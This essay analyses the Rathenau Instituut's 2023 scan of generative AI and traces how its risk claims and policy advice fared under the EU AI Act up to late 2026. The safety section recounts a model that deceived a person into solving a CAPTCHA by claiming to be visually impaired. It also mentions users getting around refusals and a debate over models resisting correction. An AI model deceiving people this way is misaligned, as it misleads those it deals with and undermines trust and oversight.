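# The Rathenau Instituut's 2023 scan of generative AI and its place in Dutch policy

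## What is the scan, who asked for it and how was it made?

The Rathenau Instituut's *Generatieve AI* is a sixty-page Dutch study of generative AI, meaning AI systems that create text, images, sound, video or computer code at a user's request. The institute calls this kind of short study a scan. The study came out on 6 December 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and was written by Jurriën Hamer, Linda Kool, Bo Hijstek, Quirine van Eeden and Djurre Das. They describe what the technology could do at the time and the risks it poses to public values, which are the things a society considers important enough to protect systematically, such as privacy, equal treatment and good work. They end with five courses of action for the Dutch government. A revised English edition, *Generative AI*, followed in March 2024.

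### The institute and its client

The Rathenau Instituut is a publicly funded body in The Hague that does research and organises debate on how science and technology affect society. Dutch politicians often use its work. In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023*, the institute counts 497 mentions of its name that year in official papers of the two chambers of parliament. It has close ties to the state but is not part of a ministry. The education minister makes appointments to its board and, under its founding decree, must have an outside committee evaluate it every five years. Its director, Eefje Cuppen, says independence is the main test when the institute decides which research requests to accept and whom to work with.

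The Rathenau Instituut introduced the Rathenau Scan in 2023 to show at a glance the main social issues around an emerging technology. The first three editions covered quantum technology, immersive technology (such as virtual reality) and generative AI. According to the institute, members of the House of Representatives and the Ministry of the Interior received them with enthusiasm. The ministry had itself commissioned the scan on generative AI.

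The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations requested the scan. It is easy to mistake for a parliamentary study because the institute also works for parliament directly; early in 2023 it presented a report on petitions and citizens' initiatives that a House committee had requested. The scan's introduction names policy-makers and politicians as the intended readers, and its five courses of action are addressed to the cabinet. The government sent the scan to the House and used it to answer requests that members had made in the spring of 2023.

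There is little sign in the text that this compromised the scan. The Rathenau Instituut calls it a realistic possibility that existing and planned policy cannot cope with generative AI. It also questions one of the cabinet's own ideas, a rapid response team of experts that might "intervene" as well as advise. It asks what intervening would mean, and how the team would relate to the supervisory authorities (the public bodies that enforce the rules) and to democratic control.

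### The moment of writing

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and quickly drew millions of users. The Dutch cabinet fell during 2023, so the scan's advice went to a caretaker government and a House elected two weeks earlier.

European law was unfinished too. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI, in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. The act treats AI largely as a matter of product safety, and its duties increase with the risk of the use. Before a "high-risk" system is sold, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets legal requirements such as those on data quality, cybersecurity and documentation. Supervisory authorities can investigate afterwards and take a product off the market if it doesn't meet the requirements.

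A chatbot fits this scheme badly because the same model can write a birthday poem or summarise a patient's file, so it has no single use by which to grade its risk. In the autumn of 2023 negotiators were therefore arguing about separate rules for foundation models, which are broadly trained models that others can adapt to many tasks. The Rathenau Instituut reports in a footnote that Germany, France and Italy objected in November that such rules would hamper start-ups. It adds that failure to agree in December could have endangered the whole act, with European elections due the next year. The institute published the scan while that question was still open, and negotiators reached a political agreement within days.

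### How the authors worked

The institute describes the scan as a short study resting on literature, workshops and interviews. An appendix names the people involved.

The authors interviewed eight experts. Lambèr Royakkers and Jeroen van den Hoven are professors of the ethics of technology, and Pim Haselager is a professor of artificial intelligence. The legal experts were Anna Gerbrandy (competition law), Lokke Moerel (global ICT law) and Naomi Appelman, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. Haroon Sheikh works at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the cabinet. Catelijne Muller is president of the Alliance for AI and sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI.

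Twelve officials from five ministries took part in a workshop. Six came from the Ministry of the Interior, which had asked for the study. Three came from Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, and one each from Foreign Affairs, Education and Justice. Two professors, Eric Postma and Frank van Harmelen, reviewed the technical chapter. Joost Gerritsen did legal fact-finding and checked the chapters on risks and policy.

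This list is respectable for a short study, but it has obvious gaps. It includes nobody from a company that builds the models. The scan discusses healthcare, defence and the labour market at some length, but no official from the ministries of Health, Defence or Social Affairs attended the workshop. The list also includes no teacher, doctor or working artist, although all three appear in the text.

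For the chapter on risks, the Rathenau Instituut searched scientific databases for words such as "ethical", "societal", "risks", "challenges" and "impacts" in combination with generative AI and large language models. These search terms favour papers about risks. That is sensible for an inventory of harms, but the results are a poor guide to how often those harms occur or how they compare with the benefits. The institute also does not report which databases it used, how many papers it found or how it chose among them, so nobody could repeat the search.

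The Rathenau Instituut acknowledges that few empirical studies of real use existed in 2023, so the chapter on what generative AI might bring draws mainly on assessments by researchers, companies and journalists. Most of the articles used for the chapter were attempts to predict uses or to judge their ethics in advance.

A bigger limit is that the scan does not analyse policy comprehensively. The authors write that the range of relevant policies was too wide for that. This explains why their central judgement is only that policy *may* prove insufficient, and why their advice to the government begins with an evaluation of Dutch and European policy. The method gives a good picture of what well-informed people in the Netherlands worried about in late 2023 and which laws they expected problems with. It cannot support a ranking of those worries by size, and the authors do not offer one.

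### Generative AI as the scan explains it

The technical chapter starts with the large language model, a program that calculates which word is most likely to come next. Given the words "The Pope believes in", it will predict "God". According to the Rathenau Instituut, the same principle extends to fragments of music or parts of an image. This is a simplification for images, because most image generators of the time were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step.

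A type of neural network called the transformer made the leap in quality possible. Older language networks processed text word by word and struggled to take a whole page into account. A transformer can do this because it processes the words in parallel and has an "attention" mechanism that indicates which parts of the context matter for each word.

The scan divides the making of a generative system into five phases. Developers first collect web pages, photos, social media conversations, books and scientific literature, and sometimes buy private datasets. In the second phase, curation, people and algorithms filter the data, for instance by removing duplicates or names. In the third, pre-training, the model learns patterns from the data by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and used 570 gigabytes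 of data.

The fourth phase is fine-tuning. A developer can train the model further on medical literature for medical use, or have people rate its answers so that it produces fewer racist or otherwise unwanted ones. The last phase is implementation, in which the model becomes a chatbot, an image generator or part of a search engine.

Foundation models are so called because they provide a general base on which specific applications are then built. "Narrow AI", by contrast, learns one task from one dataset. According to the scan, three features set generative systems apart from earlier AI. They are much better at language, they can handle several "modalities" (images, sound and video, but also protein structures and chemical compounds), and they receive general training on which many kinds of applications can build. The rest of the scan relies mostly on the third feature. Because one model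 can be used in a classroom, a hospital and a newsroom, a flaw in that model can appear in all of them.

Statistical prediction also causes generative AI's best-known defect: its output is an informed guess, and sometimes it is made up. The scan gives an example from Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in the Netherlands, when Bard linked Hugo de Jonge, a minister for the Christian Democrats, to the leadership of the rival VVD's election list.

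The chapter works as an introduction for politicians, but a few details are wrong or weakly supported. According to a footnote, a chatbot given the steps of a sum along with the question will learn to reach the right answer in future. A prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the help normally lasts only as long as the conversation. The figure for ChatGPT's running costs, 700,000 dollars a day, comes from a single news article.

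The oddest number in the scan is the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Rathenau Instituut puts it at between 1.75 trillion and a quintillion parameters and gives no source. The upper figure is more than half a million times the lower one. It is also absurd, because at two bytes per parameter, a model of that size would need two million terabytes just to store its parameters.

The error probably comes from a mistranslation. The Dutch text has "1,75 biljoen tot een triljoen". A Dutch *biljoen* is an English trillion, but a Dutch *triljoen* is a million times larger. Somebody probably read an English estimate of "a trillion", converted one end of the range and left the other unchanged. The English edition then repeated the mistake, including the powers of ten. None of the scan's conclusions depends on the figure, but the error got through two rounds of editing and a review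 by two professors.

### Two editions, two states of the law

The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, which links institutes of this kind, lists the Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* (2024) under March 2024. Much happened with the AI Act in the three months between the editions, and the revision is uneven.

The Dutch text mentions, as one option, an approach modelled on the Digital Services Act, the EU law that makes very large online platforms assess and limit the risks they create for society. In the English text, the Rathenau Instituut reports that the December 2023 agreement takes a similar approach to the most capable foundation models, whose providers must evaluate risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The footnote on the negotiations was only partly updated. It correctly opens with the outcome of the final talks that month, but then describes the EU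 institutions as still in discussion and ends with the old warning about what would happen if December brought no consensus.

The English edition also has newer figures. The Dutch text cites an August 2023 count by the American company NewsGuard of 37 websites that used chatbots to rewrite articles from established media. The English text adds NewsGuard's March 2024 count of 739 AI-generated news sites, a much broader category of sites that run with little or no human oversight. The two counts measure different things, so they don't show a twentyfold rise in seven months.

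A new passage on energy gives the electricity needed for training as 433 megawatt-hours for BLOOM, an open model, and "up to 1.287" for GPT-3. The second figure should read 1,287, because the point is a Dutch thousands separator. The passage also wrongly describes inference, the stage at which a finished model answers its users, as the phase in which it "learns from new data". During inference, the model applies what it learned in training.

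The English edition is therefore the better guide to the AI Act, while the Dutch edition shows what the government had available in December 2023. Readers cannot always tell from a citation which edition a writer used, because the English edition has a 2024 copyright line but its suggested citation is *Generatieve AI*, 2023, so its figures from March 2024 can circulate under the earlier date.

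## What did it say generative AI would do to society, and does that still hold?

The Rathenau Instituut expected generative AI to affect nearly every part of society, because one model can do many kinds of work. Most of its warnings still make sense, but its numbers are less reliable. For three figures on automation, water and jobs at risk, which readers are likely to repeat, it misstates what the sources measured.

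### Four roles

The Rathenau Instituut sorts the uses it found into four roles, which one system can combine.

As a learning tool, a chatbot can explain a physics principle to a pupil or act as a study partner. As a production tool, it makes something for the user, such as suggested answers for customer-service staff during a call. In one study, the least experienced staff gained most because the software had learned from the best performers. As a problem solver, a model might help researchers find a new drug among between 10²³ and 10⁶³ possible molecules. The fourth role is the experience tool, which people use for the conversation itself. The scan's main example is Replika, an app that offers users a digital friend.

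Students can use the same chatbot to learn from an explanation or to get a finished essay. In much of the later evidence on AI in schools, the results depend on which of these students do.

In all four roles, a person asks and a system answers. The Rathenau Instituut mentions that developers were linking models to other programs to book flights or trade shares. But none of the roles covers a system that takes over a whole assignment, which by 2026 is the main gap in the scheme.

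### Safety

A model may repeat personal information from its training data to strangers. It can also infer details people never disclosed, such as their politics or health, from clues in how they write. Imitation is another danger. According to the Rathenau Instituut, cloning a voice took about two minutes of audio in 2021 and a few seconds by the time of the scan.

Discrimination also starts with the data, because a model picks up the prejudices in its training material and performs worse for people it barely covers. For instance, there is more medical data about men than about women, and there are few web pages in small languages. Careful filtering helps, but the methods available in 2023 worked only on smaller datasets. The Rathenau Instituut concluded that nobody could guarantee that a generative system would be free of discrimination.

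That still holds, partly because it is hard to refute. A guarantee would have to cover every question a user might ask, and better average scores cannot provide one. But the claim is of little use to buyers such as hospitals and municipalities, which need to know how often a particular system treats groups differently at a particular task. The scan has no figures on that. In a footnote, the institute doubts whether anyone can remove bias completely. Elsewhere it calls preventing discrimination "currently impossible" with generative AI, which is a much stronger claim, because a developer can prevent a good deal of discrimination without preventing all of it.

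Unreliability covers both model errors and deliberate misuse. A model can give wrong advice about medication or write code with security holes, and people may rely on it anyway, as some drivers follow their navigation into danger. People may also ask a model for malware or instructions for making a bomb. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but the Rathenau Instituut notes that users often get around these safeguards.

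The Rathenau Instituut judged the technology "not yet good enough" for important processes such as medical diagnosis, because of these errors and because people cannot fully follow how a model works. However, one of its own footnotes cites Nógrádi and colleagues, who gave descriptions of neurological symptoms to ChatGPT and suggested that ChatGPT was more likely to be right than a primary-care physician.

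A system may beat a doctor on written cases and still be unfit for a ward, where somebody has to notice the symptom, catch the occasional absurd answer and explain the decision to the patient. The verdict was a judgement about the responsible use of 2023 models, not a measurement of their accuracy. Applying it to the much stronger models of 2026 would require testing them. The second half of the argument has held up better, because a doctor can't necessarily check a model's reasoning just because the model is more accurate.

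All of these problems are harder to fix because developers have only a limited understanding of how their models reach an answer, so they cannot reliably predict what a model will do in unfamiliar circumstances. Company secrecy makes the models even harder for outsiders to check. The Rathenau Instituut describes a model that asked a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. When the person wondered whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a human with a visual impairment.

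### Human-centredness

The second group of risks concerns how people develop. People often learn a difficult skill by doing simpler work first, and the Rathenau Instituut feared that generative AI would take that simpler work away. For example, an experienced writer can use a chatbot to polish an essay, but a pupil who relies on one from the beginning may not learn to write an essay from start to finish.

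This worry has gained some support. *AI is in nearly every classroom*, an article on Stanford's education research site, cites a finding from the OECD's 2026 *Digital Education Outlook* that students frequently produce stronger work with AI, but the gains often disappear when they lose access, and sometimes reverse. The reversals matter most because they suggest that the tool displaced learning that would otherwise have happened, rather than merely adding nothing to it.

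Research on AI in schools is still thin, given how common its use is. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students reported using AI for school. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found only 20 high-quality studies of cause and effect among more than 800 papers. The collection had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who also describe the March results as mixed for pupils' use and more promising for teachers' use.

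Education Week reported in November 2026, in "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple", that the larger collection included 52 causal studies. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. The scan's concern about lost skills was justified, but the risk depends heavily on which of the scan's four chatbot roles applies.

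Attachment to chatbots is harder to assess. People grow fond of cars and stuffed toys, and a chatbot also replies, instantly and with endless patience. The Rathenau Instituut asks whether users might stop needing other people or lose the habit of dealing with them. It urges extra caution with children, after Snapchat's chatbot offered to meet some of them in real life. The chatbot's behaviour has since changed.

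In a contrary case from the scan, the co-founder of Koko, a mental health app, added GPT-3 to the service and reported that users rated its messages worse once they learned a machine was involved. This suggests that some of the comfort depends on believing a human wrote the message. But the evidence is a company's own anecdote. Replika openly sells an artificial friend, so disclosure alone is unlikely to prevent attachment. The scan also raises the question of whether a chatbot that imitates a dead relative would help with grief, but it makes no prediction that later research could test.

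The Rathenau Instituut thinks generative AI could make culture more uniform. Models learn from existing work, so their output tends to reinforce existing norms. People copy the styles that do well on social media, those copies enter the next training set, and the popular styles become even more common. The institute thinks the opposite could also happen, with new genres or a revival of handmade work. It gives no reason to expect one outcome more than the other.

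### Justice: creators and data workers

The third group is about who benefits and who loses. Writers, artists, translators and programmers made much of the material that models learn from, and they may now have to compete with the models' output. The Rathenau Instituut saw two problems. One was whether developers may use the work at all, a question then before the courts. The other was what to do about output that closely imitates a creator without infringing copyright.

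Data workers, who rate models' answers during fine-tuning, get less attention in public debate. They often live in low-wage countries. They repeatedly read hateful and obscene material, which can cause psychological harm, and some employers underpay them or refuse to pay. The same work makes chatbots less offensive and less biased, so reducing the scan's first group of risks can add to the third.

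In a May 2026 publication on generative AI in science, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) again lists social exploitation among the drawbacks, alongside energy use and technological dependence.

### Energy and water

The Rathenau Instituut reports that a chat of some 20 to 50 replies requires about 500 ml of cooling water. The figure comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which estimated the water use of GPT-3. The revised paper gives 10 to 50 medium-length responses for the same amount, depending on when and where the model runs. The scan's narrower range probably comes from an earlier version of the paper.

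The bigger problem is the word "cooling". Li and colleagues add up the water that evaporates at the data centre and the water used to generate its electricity. They assume that a response takes 0.004 kilowatt-hours of server energy. An average American data centre in their sample evaporates 0.55 litres on site per kilowatt-hour. It also draws 1.17 kilowatt-hours from the grid for each one its servers use, and each of those costs 3.142 litres at the power source. The calculation is:

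0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) ≈ 0.0169 litres

That is 16.9 ml per response, of which 2.2 ml evaporates at the data centre. The difference is even larger in the Netherlands, where Li and colleagues estimate 15.9 ml per response and 0.2 ml on site. Half a litre would cover about 31 Dutch responses, with roughly 7 ml of it used to cool the data centre. This small on-site share matters considerably for Dutch political decisions about data centres and local water supplies.

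Newer figures for water use differ widely. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites Google's figure of 0.26 ml for a median prompt to its Gemini chatbot and the French company Mistral's figure of 45 ml for a 400-token query (a token is a word or part of one). Fifty exchanges would use 13 ml at Google's rate and more than two litres at Mistral's. But Google counts only on-site cooling, while Mistral includes indirect use, so the figures don't show which chatbot uses more.

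Small amounts per query can still add up. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) projected that OpenAI's GPT-4o would evaporate 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres of water that year and cause roughly 138,000 to 163,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. These outside estimates depend on assumptions about traffic. For comparison, Google's own data centres evaporated more than 23 billion litres on site in 2023 across all its services.

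The old numbers also remain in use. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (September 2026) repeated the 500 ml figure and put AI's water footprint at 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027. Li and colleagues give that range for withdrawal, meaning all the water taken from rivers and other sources, most of which goes back. They project consumption, which is what they normally mean by "footprint", at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about eleven times less. The scan did warn that no standard method existed for measuring AI's environmental impact.

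### Jobs

According to the Rathenau Instituut, researchers had calculated that generative AI could automate at least 10% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. The study, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), instead estimated that 80% of American *workers* were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks "exposed" to language models. A task counts as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without loss of quality. The paper states that this measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

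In the scan's defence, "exposed" and "automated" are closer in meaning for a single task than they seem. When Eloundou and colleagues checked their labels, halving the time a task takes corresponded closely to a model doing the core of the task or nearly all of it. But the results depend heavily on which tasks count as exposed. On human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language models of the time alone. The share rose to as much as 49% when tasks that need additional software or image tools were counted fully. The 80% figure uses a measure in between, which gives half weight to tasks that need extra software.

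The ratings also have weaknesses. GPT-4 did some of the labelling, and the human annotators mostly knew language models well but not the occupations they were rating. The ratings give a rough indication of where the technology might matter in the United States, but they don't include a timetable or a forecast of job losses.

The OECD figure is the least defensible of the three. The Rathenau Instituut writes that the share of jobs AI may affect grew from 14% in 2019 to 27% in 2022, but the two percentages measure different things. Hyee's *Technological change and the labour market* traces the 14% to an OECD study of jobs at high risk of automation, which looked at the mix of tasks within occupations and used 2012 as its reference year. Green's *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (2023) explains that the 27% is the share of employment in the quarter of occupations at highest risk of automation.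 For that measure, experts rated how easily technology could replace about 100 skills and abilities, and they considered robotics and other technologies as well as AI.

The two percentages therefore do not form a trend. The second would probably have been close to 25% however good the technology was, because a quarter of all occupations tends to employ roughly a quarter of all workers. It is also a poor guide to the effects of generative AI, because the riskiest occupations in Green's chapter include construction, farming and fishing, while the scan expects generative AI to affect mainly office and knowledge workers. Even in those occupations, only 18 to 27% of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable, according to *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, the 2022 study by Lassébie and Quintini on which the figure is based.

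The scan's broader judgement, taken from the International Labour Organisation, was that generative AI would support workers more than replace them. The argument is that jobs consist of many tasks, and technology usually takes over only some of them. Employment data from before ChatGPT fit this fairly well. Hyee reports that employment grew between 2012 and 2019 in all 21 countries in one OECD study, although by only 6% in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 18% in the other half.

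There were already reasons for caution. Green describes American evidence that firms more exposed to AI advertised fewer jobs that did not require AI skills, and case studies in which firms shrank through retirements and departures rather than layoffs. This kind of replacement is easy to miss because the people affected are never hired, rather than laid off.

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct challenge. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

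This weakens the bundle argument for freelancers. An employee whose software takes over a third of the tasks still has the other two thirds, but a freelancer sells the finished project, and if an agent can deliver that, there may be no work left for the freelancer to do with its support. The index does not measure whether clients switch, and it leaves out all work that requires physical presence, so it is not evidence of mass unemployment. But "support more than replace" now looks like a description of early use and a poor basis for planning.

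### Pressure on democracy

The Rathenau Instituut links the three groups of risk by their effect on democracy, starting with public debate. Generative AI makes false text, images and video easy to produce in bulk, and once people know this they may doubt genuine material too. Personalised news could leave citizens without shared facts or even shared experiences. Someone could also flood a public consultation or a politician's inbox with invented submissions, giving a false picture of what voters want.

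These mechanisms are plausible, but the scan's evidence is mostly of people producing misleading material with AI. It does not show how many others believed that material or changed their vote because of it.

The second part concerns the power of the few companies that decide who may use a model, at what price, what data goes into it and which answers to block. Schools, hospitals and newsrooms that come to depend on a model also depend on those decisions. Most universities are in a similar position because they cannot afford to train a leading model and have little access to the data needed to check a company's claims.

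The dispute over water is a small example of this. Outsiders can argue about the method, but they depend on the figures that companies choose to publish. Li and colleagues had to combine Microsoft's published efficiency figures with a rough energy estimate for GPT-3, which is now an old model. Google's later figure excludes the water used to generate electricity.

### Amplified risks, new risks and the dispute over extinction

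The Rathenau Instituut says in *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*, its news item about the scan, that generative AI amplifies and complicates the known risks of digitisation. The scan lists privacy, discrimination, disinformation, environmental impact and the power of technology companies among these risks. Its examples of new risks are the threat to copyright, the automation of work and the influence of technology companies on science.

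The Rathenau Instituut calls these risks "new" because they had played little or no part in Dutch policy on digitalisation and AI over the previous four years. This helps a ministry find gaps in its plans, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about the technology. As the institute itself points out, people worried about machines replacing workers long before ChatGPT. The scan also leaves lost skills, attachment and cultural sameness out of both categories, although attachment to a fluent, always available chatbot is more plausibly new than copyright problems are.

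The scan discusses the possibility that AI might threaten human survival in a text box in its technical chapter. Some experts and companies fear systems so capable and independent that they pursue goals nobody intended on a large scale. Critics consider this speculative and say it distracts from the unreliable answers, disinformation and bias that already exist. The Rathenau Instituut does not take sides. It briefly returns to the subject after the CAPTCHA story to explain why some people regard the long-term danger as incalculable, but leaves it out of its conclusions on amplified and new risks.

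The scan's neutrality was reasonable for a short study with no method for settling the question. Still, it could have described for politicians what evidence would make either side more credible, such as tests of whether models deceive people or resist correction. The opacity it describes is also a problem for both camps, because outsiders need access to the models to investigate either bias or loss of control.

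## What did it recommend, and how has that advice fared in law?

The Rathenau Instituut saw a "real possibility" that existing and planned policy will not be strong enough to deal with generative AI, particularly on non-discrimination, safety, competition, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. The scan does not predict that policy will fall short. The institute's news item used slightly stronger wording, calling this a "very real possibility".

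The scan gives the cabinet five courses of action:

1. Make it possible to take harmful applications off the market.
2. Make legal frameworks future-proof.
3. Invest in international AI policy, to steer how technology companies innovate.
4. Set an ambitious agenda for socially responsible generative AI.
5. Encourage public debate on whether the technology is desirable.

The first has the most developed argument, and it depends heavily on the AI Act.

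### A brake on harmful applications

In the Dutch edition, the Rathenau Instituut compares the power to withdraw a product to a brake that society must be able to pull. It expected the AI Act to provide this power in several steps. The maker of a foundation model would first evaluate certain aspects of the model and document how it was developed. A developer who then used the model in a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, would also need a conformity assessment. Depending on the system, the developer could carry out the assessment itself or would need an independent third party to do it.

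Unlike other product checks, this assessment covers human rights. The developer must describe the risks to fundamental rights and take measures against bias in the training data. The European Parliament also wanted the organisation using the system to assess its effect on those rights, because a municipality or hospital may create risks that the developer could not foresee. The brake would be the supervisory authorities' power to withdraw a product after its launch.

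The first of three obstacles the scan lists is that most providers and users lack the human rights expertise to check their own products. The final law still relies heavily on such checks. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone high-risk systems that outside bodies have a role in assessing. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore assesses it itself.

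The second obstacle is the workload of the supervisory authorities. They have to supervise many providers, and the authorities for data protection, markets and product safety have to coordinate their work.

The Rathenau Instituut considers the third obstacle more fundamental. Product safety law works with measurable limits, such as those on radiation from a smartphone, but human rights are open norms, general requirements that someone still has to make measurable. It is therefore unclear when a developer has reduced the risk of discrimination to an "acceptable" level, and to whom that level must be acceptable.

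### Choosing a test for discrimination

The scan notes that methods for detecting bias rest on different ideas of fairness, but it gives no worked example. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the required diploma. A program selects exactly the people with the diploma. It passes a test that compares selection rates among qualified men and women, because it selects all of them, but it fails a test that compares overall selection rates, because it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

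The program can pass the second test only by rejecting some qualified men, accepting some unqualified women, or both. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict as long as the two groups differ in how many people have the diploma. The choice of test depends partly on whether one sees that difference as relevant to the job or as the result of earlier unequal treatment. Someone has to choose, and then decide how large a remaining gap is acceptable.

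The scan predicted that standards bodies would provide the answer in practice, followed by the courts. It named the international body ISO and the Netherlands Standardisation Forum. For the AI Act, the job of writing standards went to the European bodies CEN and CENELEC and their joint committee, JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the act, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A committee's choice of bias test could therefore matter more to companies than the general wording of the law.

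The Rathenau Instituut wanted politicians and citizens to stay involved in these choices. JTC 21 has a task group to help all relevant parties take part, according to slides published by the Council of the European Union. But a complainant to the European Ombudsman pressed the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the committee.

Time pressure has made involvement harder. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote if its consultation has a positive outcome. Anyone can still comment during the consultation, but when the vote is skipped, the committee saves the comments for the next version. Someone could therefore object to a bias measure on time and still find it in the first standard that companies use.

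### Late standards and a later law

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. Such a standard usefully covers how a company organises its checks, but it does not settle what counts as fair. Other work was further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a consultation draft in May 2026, and the catalogue entry for its *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, gives a publication date of January 2027.

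The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For stand-alone systems they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The European Union's two main reasons for the delay were that the standards and the national authorities were late. These reasons are close to the scan's second and third obstacles, so the doubts it raised about enforcement were well founded. Extra time can help with unfinished standards and understaffed authorities, but it doesn't settle which idea of fairness to choose.

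Older systems also get an exemption. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. The exemption covers new copies of the same system sold after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030.

### Permits, prior consultation and start-ups

The scan offers two ways to strengthen the AI Act. Under a permit system, a supervisory authority would have to approve an AI application before its release. A lighter option is prior consultation, which already exists in EU privacy law. There, an organisation that finds a high remaining risk in its own assessment must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

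Under the AI Act, a self-assessed product can go on sale unless an authority intervenes, while a permit requirement would keep it off the market until an authority approved it. This would help with the first obstacle, because the authority could employ the experts that companies lack. But it would make the second worse by sending every application to the same authority, and it would leave the third unsolved. The scan doesn't discuss this trade-off. Prior consultation for a small number of very influential applications looks more practical.

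The main objection to stricter rules was that they hamper start-ups, a concern Germany, France and Italy raised in November 2023. They were discussing foundation models rather than permits, but the objection applies more strongly to permits, since a large company can more easily pay for lawyers and wait for months.

The objection is weaker for rules that cover only the most capable models. The Rathenau Instituut estimated that training a model with computing power similar to that of the large technology companies costs close to 100 million dollars, which few start-ups can pay. Most start-ups build on somebody else's model and need information from its maker to meet their own duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, if another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that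 nobody may change its system in this way.

The EU imposed separate duties on generative AI models, with heavier ones for the most capable. It did not introduce permits or general prior consultation for generative AI.

### The final duties for models and who enforces them

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI models" for foundation models. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

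Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and attacks, and report serious incidents.

The scan's English edition was wrong about two parts of this outcome. It predicted mandatory independent assessment, but the act lets providers carry out the evaluation themselves. It also predicted that a European Artificial Intelligence Board would enforce the rules, but that power belongs to the Commission, which acts through its AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

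These duties address much of the scan's concern because they apply to the model itself, whatever people use it for. The threshold is weaker because it is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Rathenau Instituut had already warned that the criteria for judging capabilities were still being researched.

The Digital Omnibus also makes it easier to take AI systems off the market. It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The office can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and order a system to be withdrawn or recalled. National authorities can ask it to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

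However, an investigation requires a suspected breach of the act, so the office can't act on a harm that the legislature hasn't described. A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category, and the duties for that category don't apply yet. For now, the office can mainly enforce the bans and the transparency rules against such a system, and a chatbot that leaves pupils worse at writing probably breaks neither.

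### Deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case in which the law moved towards the scan's advice. In 2023, the AI Act proposal imposed only transparency duties on people who generate deepfakes. Dutch prosecutors were exploring whether they could use the Criminal Code against "deep nudes". The Rathenau Instituut listed two alternatives: ban specific uses, or classify deepfakes as high-risk.

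The EU chose to ban nudification apps, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activities without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

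A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended for this purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose.

This rule is much more concrete than one based on an acceptable risk of discrimination, because an investigator can check what an image shows and whether the person in it consented. But the safeguards still depend on an open norm, since somebody must decide how often a general image generator may fail before its protection is inadequate.

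NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the report shows how much depends on enforcement, particularly against anonymous or foreign operators who may not fear a European fine.

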